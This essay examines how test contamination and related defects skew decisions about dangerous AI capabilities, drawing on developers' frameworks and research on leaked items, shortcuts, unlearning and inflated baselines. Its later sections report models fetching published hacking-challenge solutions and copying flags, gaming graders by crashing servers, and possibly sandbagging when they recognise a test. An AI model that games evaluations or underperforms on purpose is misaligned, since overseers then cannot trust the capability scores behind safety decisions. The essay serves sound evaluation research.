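# Which way test contamination biases decisions about dangerous AI capabilities

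## How a test score becomes a decision about safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. Several of these companies have publicly promised to guard a model more strictly or hold it back if it proves dangerous enough. Keeping that promise depends on the tests, and a common defect in tests is contamination, the exposure of a model to test questions, answers or close variants of them. Contamination usually makes a score too high. Whether it also makes the resulting decisions too cautious depends on how a company gets from the score to the decision.

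Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about handling dangerous pathogens, having decided beforehand that a score of 60% will count as an alarm. The model answers 126 correctly, which is 63%. An engineer then discovers that some of the questions may have been in the training data. One employee argues that the model has reached the alarm threshold and that the company should apply the safeguards it promised, since the worst outcome is some weeks of unnecessary work. Another argues that the contamination makes the score meaningless and that the release can go ahead.

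Either the colleague or the first speaker could be right, because the score doesn't show how many of the 126 correct answers the model got only because it remembered the items. If it got seven that way, its clean score (the score it would get had it never been exposed to the items) is 119 out of 200, or 59.5%. If it got only four that way, the clean score is 61%.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as developing a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an OpenAI policy, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

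The cheapest tests are multiple choice. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document for a tool that browses the web and writes research reports, lists biology questions from this benchmark among its tests. Hacking challenges are more demanding. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string (the flag). OpenAI used exercises at high-school, college and professional level. Expert-led trials take the most time and money. In these, specialists probe the model by hand, or an outside group runs a laboratory study.

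Some of these tests leak more easily than others. A multiple-choice item has one fixed answer that fits in a line of text, so a single web page can spoil it. Hacking challenges can leak too, because participants in competitions publish accounts of how they found the flag. If an expert invents a task on the day of the test, the model can't have memorized it, but other teams have no fixed score to reproduce.

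Each of these tests is a proxy for the actual harm and can overstate or understate the danger. OpenAI worries mainly about scores that are too low. Its testers use the highest-capability settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world. But if a test is contaminated, leaked answers can raise the score above the model's real ability, and testers no longer know whether it is a lower bound.

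### Thresholds, and ruling them out

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified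 those safeguards.

None of these definitions specifies a test score, so OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached the capability. The 60% in the example is such an alarm line. A crossing is a result at or above the line. It is a true crossing if the model has the capability and a false alarm if it does not. The opposite error is a miss, a decision that treats a model as below the threshold when it has the capability.

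Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force in December 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May, but described the framework as the foundation of its approach. It used the framework's definitions again in September, when *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first Critical designation. OpenAI promised a revision of the framework in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was describing a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development or deployment to the next.

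Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked whether it can rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Ruling this out is a stronger claim than failing to show that the model has reached it, because a short or badly run test can miss a real danger. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It conceded in the same note that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI likewise announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and it added monitoring before reaching a final view.

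GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy tied each capability level to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest published version appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still defines thresholds, but it now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. It also says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

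Anthropic will consider its AI research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. No test score corresponds to either condition, so Anthropic makes its case in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. A contaminated test therefore affects one piece of evidence in a longer argument, and outsiders have no published cutoff score to check the decision against.

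### From score to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, from February 2025, describes how the testing team used "indicators" to link test results to possible risk levels. When a model met an indicator or seemed close to it, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, analyzed the data further before setting a risk level.

The levels at that time were low, medium, high and critical. Version 2 of the framework dropped the lower two and kept the sequence. Staff now compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the group reads them. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their lines, it can find that the model has not crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", expert-led work of the kind described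 above. The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has named, who makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The 63% score crosses the line, which starts a review but does not by itself require any safeguard. The suspicion of contamination goes into the Capabilities Report as an observation that affects how to read the score. The group could then accept the crossing or order a deep dive. OpenAI mentions finding that a model is below the threshold only for scores that stayed below their lines, but it does not present its list of options as complete. It also bases the determination on "holistic judgment" and gives the methodological robustness of the results as an example of what the group should weigh, so the wording seems to leave room for the colleague's view.

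That room for judgment is reasonable, because a defective test should count for less. But the people who judge how serious the defect is already know the score, and they know that accepting it may delay a product. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. If the group sets aside a threshold crossing for a reason it chose after seeing the result, it is applying a post hoc discount, which may be correct, convenient, or both.

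### Two routes to contamination

Contamination in training happens when test items, their answers or close variants end up in a model's training data. Learning virology from textbooks does not count, because that knowledge would help just as much with unpublished questions, while a memorized answer key helps only with the items on it. Developers try to keep test material out of the training data.

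Exclusion is not enough once a model can browse the web, because the model can look up answers during the test. OpenAI concluded that it needed tests whose solutions appear nowhere on the public internet. In its hacking exercises, lookup was sometimes hard to classify. Some cases were clear, such as when a model opened a published solution and copied the flag. In others, the model came across a partial solution or the challenge's source code without searching for it. In still others, it searched for a solution and found one to a different challenge, which OpenAI thought should not count as contamination.

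A developer must decide which attempts are contaminated before it can ask how much contamination matters. In the 200-question example, a strict definition might remove three items and a loose one thirty, and the scores on the two remaining sets could fall on opposite sides of 60%.

### Recording the rule first

In pre-registration, a practice from medicine and psychology, researchers record what they will measure and how they will analyze it before they see any data. It is meant to stop them from choosing, perhaps without noticing, the analysis that gives the answer they wanted, and to let readers see which analyses were planned. A pre-registered rule for a dangerous-capability evaluation would record the tests, the grounds for excluding items and the consequences of each result before anyone sees a score. OpenAI meets part of this standard by fixing its indicative thresholds in advance,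 but it leaves the treatment of a suspect score to judgment.

### The case for thinking the error is a safe one

The first speaker in the example relied on an argument that seems reasonable on its face. It has four premises:

1. Contamination raises scores on hazard tests.
2. Higher scores cause more crossings.
3. Crossings bring safeguards.
4. Needless safeguards cost less than missing ones.

The conclusion is that contamination, though a defect, biases decisions toward caution. If so, it is a much smaller worry in hazard tests than in ordinary benchmarks, where an inflated score only makes the product look better than it is.

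The first two premises can be expressed as simple arithmetic. Let C be the clean score, D the points that contamination adds, and L the alarm line, so the observed score is C + D. If D is never negative, any model with C at or above L also has C + D at or above L, so contamination cannot move a model below the line. It can move a model over the line only if the clean score falls short by D or less. With a line at 60%, five added points change the result only for models with clean scores from 55% to just under 60%. This argument depends on D never being negative, which is an empirical claim about models and tests.

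The fourth premise, about how much harm each kind of mistake does, is plausible when the missing safeguard would have stopped an attack that killed thousands. But false alarms also do harm. OpenAI warned users that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Which mistake does more harm overall also depends on how often each occurs.

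The argument depends most on the third premise, which mathematics can't settle. If a company automatically applied safeguards to every model at or above the line, contamination could never cause a miss that a clean test would have avoided. At OpenAI, crossing the line leads to a review, and the reviewers may consider whether the test was sound. The decision then depends on both the score and how much the reviewers trust it. Contamination raises the score, but evidence of contamination lowers their trust in it, and these effects may not cancel out.

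In the version of the example where four answers came from memory, suppose the model really does have the capability. On a clean test it would have scored 61%, and the company would have had to respond to it crossing the threshold, because there would have been no leak to blame. With the leak it scores 63%, the colleague wins the argument, and the company releases the model without the safeguards, so the contamination causes a miss even though it raised the score.

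## How far memorized answers can raise a hazard score

The argument's first two premises are that contamination raises scores and that higher scores cause more threshold crossings. How much either matters depends on how many test items the model saw in training, how well it does on them, and how well it would have done without having seen them.

### The false-alarm band

Let c be the share of test items to which the model has had exposure, and m its accuracy on those items. Let p be the clean score (C in the arithmetic above). If the exposed items are about as hard as the rest, the observed score S is:

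S = (1 − c)p + cm

The first part of the sum comes from items that are new to the model, and the second from items it has seen before. Contamination changes the score by S − p, which equals c(m − p). It therefore raises the score a lot only when the model has seen many of the items and would otherwise have got most of them wrong. If m is lower than p, contamination lowers the score.

A model with a clean score of (L − cm)/(1 − c) just reaches an alarm line L. Models with clean scores between that value and L cross the line only because of the exposure. If the clean score is a reasonably accurate measure of capability, these crossings are false alarms.

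Suppose the line is 60% and m is 95%. If 20% of the items were exposed, they contribute 19 points to the model's score. To reach the line, the model needs another 41 points from the remaining 80% of the test, which requires a clean score of 51.25%. False alarms can then come only from models with clean scores between 51.25% and 60%. With 5% of the items exposed, the range is about 58.2% to 60%.

| Share of items exposed | Lowest clean score that still crosses a 60% line | Width of the false-alarm band |
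|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.6% | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 58.2% | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 56.1% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 51.25% | 8.75 points |
| 30% | 45.0% | 15.0 points |

So contamination changes decisions only when a score is near the line, and a developer who can estimate c and m can calculate how near it has to be. The model in the 200-question example scored 63%. If m is 95%, its clean score stays at or above 60% as long as no more than 17 of the questions were contaminated. The clean score is 62.5% under a strict definition of contamination that flags 3 questions, and 57.4% under a loose one that flags 30.

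On a test of 200 independent questions, chance is a larger source of error than light contamination. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, almost twice the width of the band at 5% exposure.

How often a model's score lands in the band depends on how much scores rise from one model to the next. Suppose each new model's clean score is 10 points higher than the last, and the line falls at a random point between two consecutive scores. The chance that one of the models lands in the band is then about 18% if 5% of the items are exposed, and about 88% if 20% are.

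### Test items planted in training data

To measure inflation directly, researchers need the clean score, which a developer with one finished model usually doesn't know. Some researchers have solved this by training a second model that never sees the test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Both models in each pair learned from the same ordinary web text, but one also saw planted passages, including items from several public tests. The researchers randomly chose how often each item appeared, from zero to 256 times.

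For models trained on 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. The gains hardly spread to unseen items from the same tests, which supports the formula's assumption that only the exposed items gain. The same number of copies had less effect in models trained on five times as much text. When the researchers planted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. Larger models memorized from fewer copies. An item's presence in the training data therefore doesn't determine m by itself, because m also depends on the number of copies, their timing and the size of the model.

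In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter pair to measure how much exposed items change a whole test score. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of them exposed, and compared each score with what the clean twin would have scored. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the uncorrected score was off by 1.8 points when the model had seen each exposed item once. The error rose to 6.4 points at 16 copies and 13.1 points at 64 or 256 copies. Dividing these errors by the 30% share gives the difference between m and p, which was about 6 points after one copy and about 44 points after 64 or 256.

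At the heaviest exposure, the error also differed widely between tests. It was 4.6 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and 24.0 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. PopQA requires the model to write the answer, so the model can't earn points by picking among options, and memorized answers can raise its score more.

In the same study, the error depended on how difficult the exposed items were. When the heavily exposed MMLU items were ones the clean model found easy, the error was only 0.5 points, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. When they were the hard ones, the error was 29.2 points, close to the 30-point maximum for a test with 30% of its items exposed. The added points equal c times the gap between m and the clean accuracy on the exposed items alone. In the worked example with 20% exposure, if the model would otherwise have missed every exposed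 item, contamination adds 19 points and the false-alarm band runs from 41% to 60%. A developer who assumes average difficulty could underestimate the band's width by half.

Economists Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the exposed items are probably mostly easy ones, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and share them less widely. If so, contamination is concentrated where it does the least damage. That is plausible for ordinary benchmarks in general, but it offers little reassurance about a hazard test whose expert-written questions are all on the public web.

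Longer answers are harder to reproduce from memory. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set has 5,000 competition problems that require a worked solution. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100.

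They then gave the models two rewritten versions of the problems, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers changed. Accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04%, the same as for models that had never seen the test, so the whole gain had come from memory. The models were tiny and could solve almost nothing unaided, so their accuracy fell more sharply than a capable model's would. Contamination raised scores less when solutions were long or when the models chose each word more randomly. At 1,000 copies, raising the sampling temperature (which controls that randomness) from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 40.

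Both the Hubble models and the MATH models were exposed to the test items during pretraining, when a model learns from a large amount of general text. Exposure during fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts the model to particular tasks, can raise scores with far fewer repetitions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with a model of about 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks, mostly of mathematics. After fine-tuning on three repetitions of all six, the model averaged 53.27%, compared with 42.47% for a model fine-tuned only on clean examples. Here c is 100%, so the observed score equals m, which was far below 95%. On one of the six benchmarks, the contaminated model did no better than the clean one.

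*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), which tests ways of repairing contaminated benchmarks, reports that intensive deliberate contamination raised accuracy by 1.9 to 78.7 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. That range is too wide for any standard deduction for contamination to be right. A developer would need an estimate for the particular model and test, but the amount of contamination in a commercial model is usually unknown. Contamination detectors do little better than chance when the model has seen an item only once, although the MMLU result suggests that such light exposure also has little effect on the score.

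### Answers found during the test

When a model can browse the web, its logs often show which items it looked up, so c is easier to measure than it is for training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks. They flagged a question whenever an agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The share was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.15% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

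On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was about 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the others. A 20-point gain on 3.4% of the questions adds roughly 0.7 points to the total score. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them dropped by about 15%, which is good evidence that the leak raised the score. The rerun blocked only one website, though, and the researchers found signs that pages elsewhere also helped.

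Leaks can be much more common on older tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers six medical benchmarks, with most experiments run on Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches are fully visible. The paper distinguishes between pages that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the items. A hazard test with that much exposure, an m of 95% and a line at 60% would have a false-alarm band about 11 points wide.

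These experiments also measure m. When the agent had found an answer but had not seen the question on a separate page, it was right about 96% of the time on MedQA, 97% on a medical subset of MMLU and 98% on MedMCQA, but only about 73% on MedXpertQA, a harder test. An m of 95% is therefore realistic for looked-up answers to many multiple-choice questions, though too high for some tests. Seeing the question without the answer did not reliably help.

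Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That number matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on those where its searches turned up no benchmark-related page (20.78%). This difference measures inflation only if the two sets of questions are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without such pages. The 4% figure is best treated as a rough upper estimate for the Humanity's Last Exam questions.

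Many of a test's answers can leak without raising a model's score much. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search, including any leaked answers it found, added only two points. The model already knew nearly all the answers, which left little room for improvement. A reviewer who knew only that 60% of the questions had leaked might discard the result, even though the model would have passed almost any threshold without the web.

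### Published solutions to hacking challenges

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has searched its own test records for cases where models cheated. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, summarizes the results and distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets access to information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring without performing the intended task.

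CAISI found solution contamination on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions for human hackers. Some models used their programming tools to fetch published solutions, and sometimes copied the flag directly. Successful attempts that used this contamination made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Taken at face value, that share would raise a score by less than a third of a percentage point.

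That average covers many models, most of which never solved a challenge by looking up the answer. CAISI identified three such solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by its older o3, and none by any other model it tested. In a single run through 40 challenges, each challenge solved by lookup counts for 2.5 points, more than the whole false-alarm band at 5% exposure. GPT-5 and o3 were also among the newer and more capable models, so an average over 2025 models is a poor guide to what a stronger agent would do. The automated search may have missed some cases, and it could not count flags that a model had memorized in training.

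Grader gaming had a larger effect. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a known software flaw, at least 4.80% of logs contained a success that came from cheating. In these cases, models crashed the target server with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Such cheating also inflates the score, but it isn't contamination, and keeping the test secret would not prevent it.

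Evaluators can reduce both problems. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also suggests that test developers share written solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) manually reviews the transcripts of all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated its estimates.

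### Guessing from the answer options

A model can also gain points on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject or remembering the items. WMDP-Bio, the biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models the answer options but not the questions. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Always picking the longest option scored 46%.

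Models that had memorized the benchmark could have recognized the options. O'Brien and colleagues included Meta's Llama 3.3 partly to test this. Its knowledge reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public, so memorization probably doesn't explain its score. Models can apparently guess many answers from the options alone.

All three models got 405 of the questions right without seeing them. Removing these left 868, a subset the researchers call WMDP-Bio Robust. They then tested a model they had trained on unfiltered text. It scored 52.79% on the full test, 73.33% on the 405 questions and 43.20% on the other 868. The shortcut questions therefore raised its overall score by almost 10 points, a larger effect than any of the search studies measured for contamination.

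Some of that gap may exist because the removed questions were easier even without the shortcuts. But the researchers had also trained a model on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats, and it scored 49.14% on the shortcut questions and 34.68% on the other 868. A model with little of the relevant knowledge could therefore gain many points from the wording of the options.

Memorization and this shortcut both inflate the score, but they need different fixes. A model that has learned to spot the likely option can also do so on new, unpublished questions with the same flaw, while a memorized answer helps only on questions the model has already seen. In the formula, the shortcut raises p itself, so a score that crosses the alarm line can be a false alarm even when c is zero. A developer can allow for a known shortcut when setting the alarm line, or drop the flawed questions.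 Contamination is harder to allow for in advance because the exposed share can differ between models.

### Which hazard tests leak most

Public multiple-choice tests are the most exposed to contamination. WMDP-Bio, for example, has been available since March 2024. Older tests are at greater risk. Exam-preparation sites and forums have widely copied the older medical benchmarks, for instance. Restricting access after publication is only partly effective, because anyone who already has the dataset can upload it again.

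In a published hacking challenge, a model that doesn't have the flag must carry out the attack. Doing this from memory means reproducing a long series of steps, and the MATH experiments suggest that memory is less dependable for that. The share of challenges with a published solution is therefore an upper limit on c, and the share a model solved by lookup can be far smaller.

Tests that experts write and keep unpublished are the least exposed. The testing environment has to be kept secret too, since models in CAISI's tests once found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Questions drawn from published research are still partly exposed, because a model that can browse the web may find the source paper. If it does, the result less clearly overstates the danger, since someone planning an attack could use the model to find the same paper.

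## When exposure to the test lowers the measured danger

The argument that contamination is a safe error assumes that it raises scores on hazard tests. It did in most of the experiments with planted test items, where researchers gave the models correct answers and the models were free to use them. Outside such experiments, the leaked answers may be wrong, or the model may not be free to use them. A score can also mislead because of how the developer trained the model or set the alarm threshold.

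### Wrong answers and withheld answers

Contamination lowers a score when m, the model's accuracy on the exposed items, is below p, its clean score. Suppose a model with a clean score of 65% has seen 20% of the items and gets only 25% of those right, no better than guessing. It scores 57%, so if the threshold for review is 60%, nobody reviews the model even though its clean score is above the threshold. The same would happen to any model with a clean score between 60% and 68.75%. If the model had seen only 5% of the items, this band would be 1.8 points wide.

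A model that memorized leaked answers loses points for it only when those answers differ from the grading key. They may differ because the test's developers corrected some items after publication or because people posted wrong answers online, but both probably affect few items. If the leaked key contains a mistake and the testers grade with the same key, a model that memorized the mistake gets credit for it.

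Even deliberate attempts to teach a model falsehoods can fail. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite scientific texts related to biological threats to include both subtle and blatant errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false documents did not substantially lower scores on the biology questions, and fine-tuning on them often raised the scores of models trained on filtered text. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the answer options. They tested false documents, not false answer keys, but the result makes it less likely that stray errors on the web often push m below p.

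Withheld answers are much more common. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse test questions, and counting those refusals as errors understates its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports "refusal-based underperformance" on some of its biology tests. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

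Outside testers may have access only to the product with its safeguards on. When they tested an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, through Anthropic's API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, testers could count the refusal as a failure or retry the prompt on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Neither choice measures what Fable 5 itself could do.

A refusal counts as contamination only if the developer used test items or close variants in the refusal training. The model would then refuse those items more often than new ones. If the topic prompts the refusal, the model would refuse a new question on the same topic too, so the refusal is not contamination. Reviewers who read the transcripts can usually see both kinds of refusal.

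### Training against the test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) both as a measure of hazardous knowledge and as a target for unlearning, which is altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Companies kept their own hazard tests private, so outside researchers had no common way to tell whether an unlearning method worked. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version researchers now use has 3,668 questions, more than half on cybersecurity, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026).

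Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. That is a fair inference if nobody trained the model with the test in mind. Their unlearning method disrupts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text. They measured success by the drop in the WMDP score. Later researchers have done the same, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still treats lower accuracy as stronger forgetting. But a model can score low either because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer expresses it, and picking the method with the lowest score does not distinguish between the two.

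This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, uses the law to connect failures of capability benchmarks with failures of safety metrics. Unlearning need not involve contamination in the strict sense, since researchers usually train on documents about the test's subjects and not on its questions. But WMDP comes with a collection of such documents for biology, so the training closely matches what the test measures.

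In one experiment the knowledge clearly remained. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and doesn't change its weights (the stored numbers that contain what it has learned). Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to chance, while the score on MMLU, the general academic exam, fell by less than a point. If the alarm line had been 40%, switching the method on would have moved the model from above the line to below it with the same weights.

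When a method does change the weights, researchers check whether the knowledge is gone by training the model further. In most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments, much of the lost score came back:

- *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers a number of well-known methods. None prevented relearning on the biology questions once the researchers had tried enough learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. They kept the final test questions out of the retraining.
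- In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with a standard method went from 26% to 51% on the biology questions after three passes through the retraining material. With 60 retraining samples, it reached 63%.
- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that on three of the models tested, the methods that looked best before retraining gave back the most after it. On one model, two methods that had brought accuracy close to chance gave back about 27 and 28 points.

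Retraining might teach the model the material again instead of uncovering knowledge it had retained. The best evidence against this comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text. Its effect quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which could hardly have taught it much about biological threats. The models trained on filtered text did not improve after the same fine-tuning, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats.

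The other results are harder to interpret because a model can use shortcuts in the answer options to guess correctly. Part of the rise from 26% to 51% could come from the model recovering this ability. The rise to 63% is harder to explain that way.

Newer methods may last longer. The one in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* held accuracy at about 26% after the same three passes. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), models scored nearly the same before retraining, but those with the paper's method added regained less on held-out questions. The inventors of each method ran the tests, and a more determined attacker might do better.

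Whether suppressed knowledge matters depends on who can access the model. If the developer keeps the weights secure and nobody can retrain the model, a low score may accurately reflect what users can obtain. The score is much weaker evidence about a model whose weights are public or stolen. Li and colleagues also suggested giving the public the unlearned model and approved users the original, and the original would then need its own score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls for companies to report results from before and after they apply such safeguards.

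Unlearning aimed at WMDP is routine in research, mostly on open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It is probably much less common in threshold decisions at the leading companies, especially where they test a version without safeguards. Unlearning can lower a model's score from above an alarm threshold to chance, a far larger effect than wrong answers are likely to have.

### An inflated yardstick

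Contamination can also hide a danger by raising the score of the earlier model used as a baseline. Suppose that model scored 50%, and a developer sets the alarm threshold 20 points higher, at 70%. If the model would have scored only 40% without contamination, the threshold should have been 60%. A new model that has seen none of the test items and scores 65% would then not trigger the alarm.

If both models saw the same test items, the errors only partly cancel. Leaked answers raise the earlier model's score more, because it would have got more of those questions wrong. When the share of exposed items, c, and the accuracy on them are the same for both models, the observed improvement equals (1 − c) times the real one. At 20% exposure, a real gain of 25 points is measured as 20, so any real gain between 20 and 25 points is measured as less than the 20-point threshold. At 5% exposure, a real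 gain of about 21 points reaches the threshold.

Anthropic compares new models with old ones when it judges whether AI research is accelerating. Its capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, slightly above the previous high of 160.73, set by Claude Opus 5. Anthropic compared the new score with a trend line fitted to earlier models and saw no further acceleration. If contamination had inflated the older scores more than the new one, a real acceleration could look like steady progress. Combining many benchmarks limits the effect of a leak in any one, and Anthropic gave more weight to its employees' experience working with the model.

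Human scores are a safer baseline because training data can't inflate them. Anthropic compares its models with an expert average of 22.1% on a virology test, where Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. For a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic used unpublished data and the results of 57 human participants.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have outsiders evaluate their models, but they can claim an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Such a model may also be exempt from a requirement to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the judgment of similar safety rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. If contamination had raised the reference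 model's score from 40% to 50%, an uncontaminated new model that scored 50% would look comparable while being 10 points more capable.

This may be the most common downward error, since developers routinely compare new models with old ones and older public tests have had the most time to leak. The error is usually small if both models had similar exposure to the test. It grows when a developer cleans the new model's training data or switches to fresh questions but keeps the old baseline.

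### Recognizing the test

A model can also score too low because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Joe O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Apollo Research have all shown that leading models can reliably tell tests from real use.

Exposure to published tests could lower a model's score by teaching it what tests look like, if it underperforms when it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that models' ability to pick out evaluations depended largely on the benchmark's format. Unlike a memorized answer, recognition can affect items the model has never seen, so the share of leaked items doesn't limit the error in the score. If a model that would otherwise score 65% recognizes half the questions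 as test questions and drops to 50% on those, it scores 57.5% overall.

Anthropic has written that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated. The company's 2026 Risk Report allows that models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe, according to the journalist Sweta Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The risk report also says that models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests, either because humans instruct them to or by their own choice.

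There is little direct evidence that exposure to a test has lowered a published hazard score. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's biology and cybersecurity tests and generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. However, Anthropic called the audit lightweight, and a transcript may not show why a model failed.

Awareness of being tested also has no single consistent effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared 35 models and found that explicitly telling them they were being tested helped weak models and hurt strong ones trained to follow instructions. A model trying to pass may also look for the answers. OpenAI disclosed that its models had tried to reach the solutions to a cybersecurity test, though it did not conclude that they knew they were being tested. Deliberate underperformance therefore seems rare so far, but it is the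 hardest of these errors to rule out.

### When contamination can only raise a score

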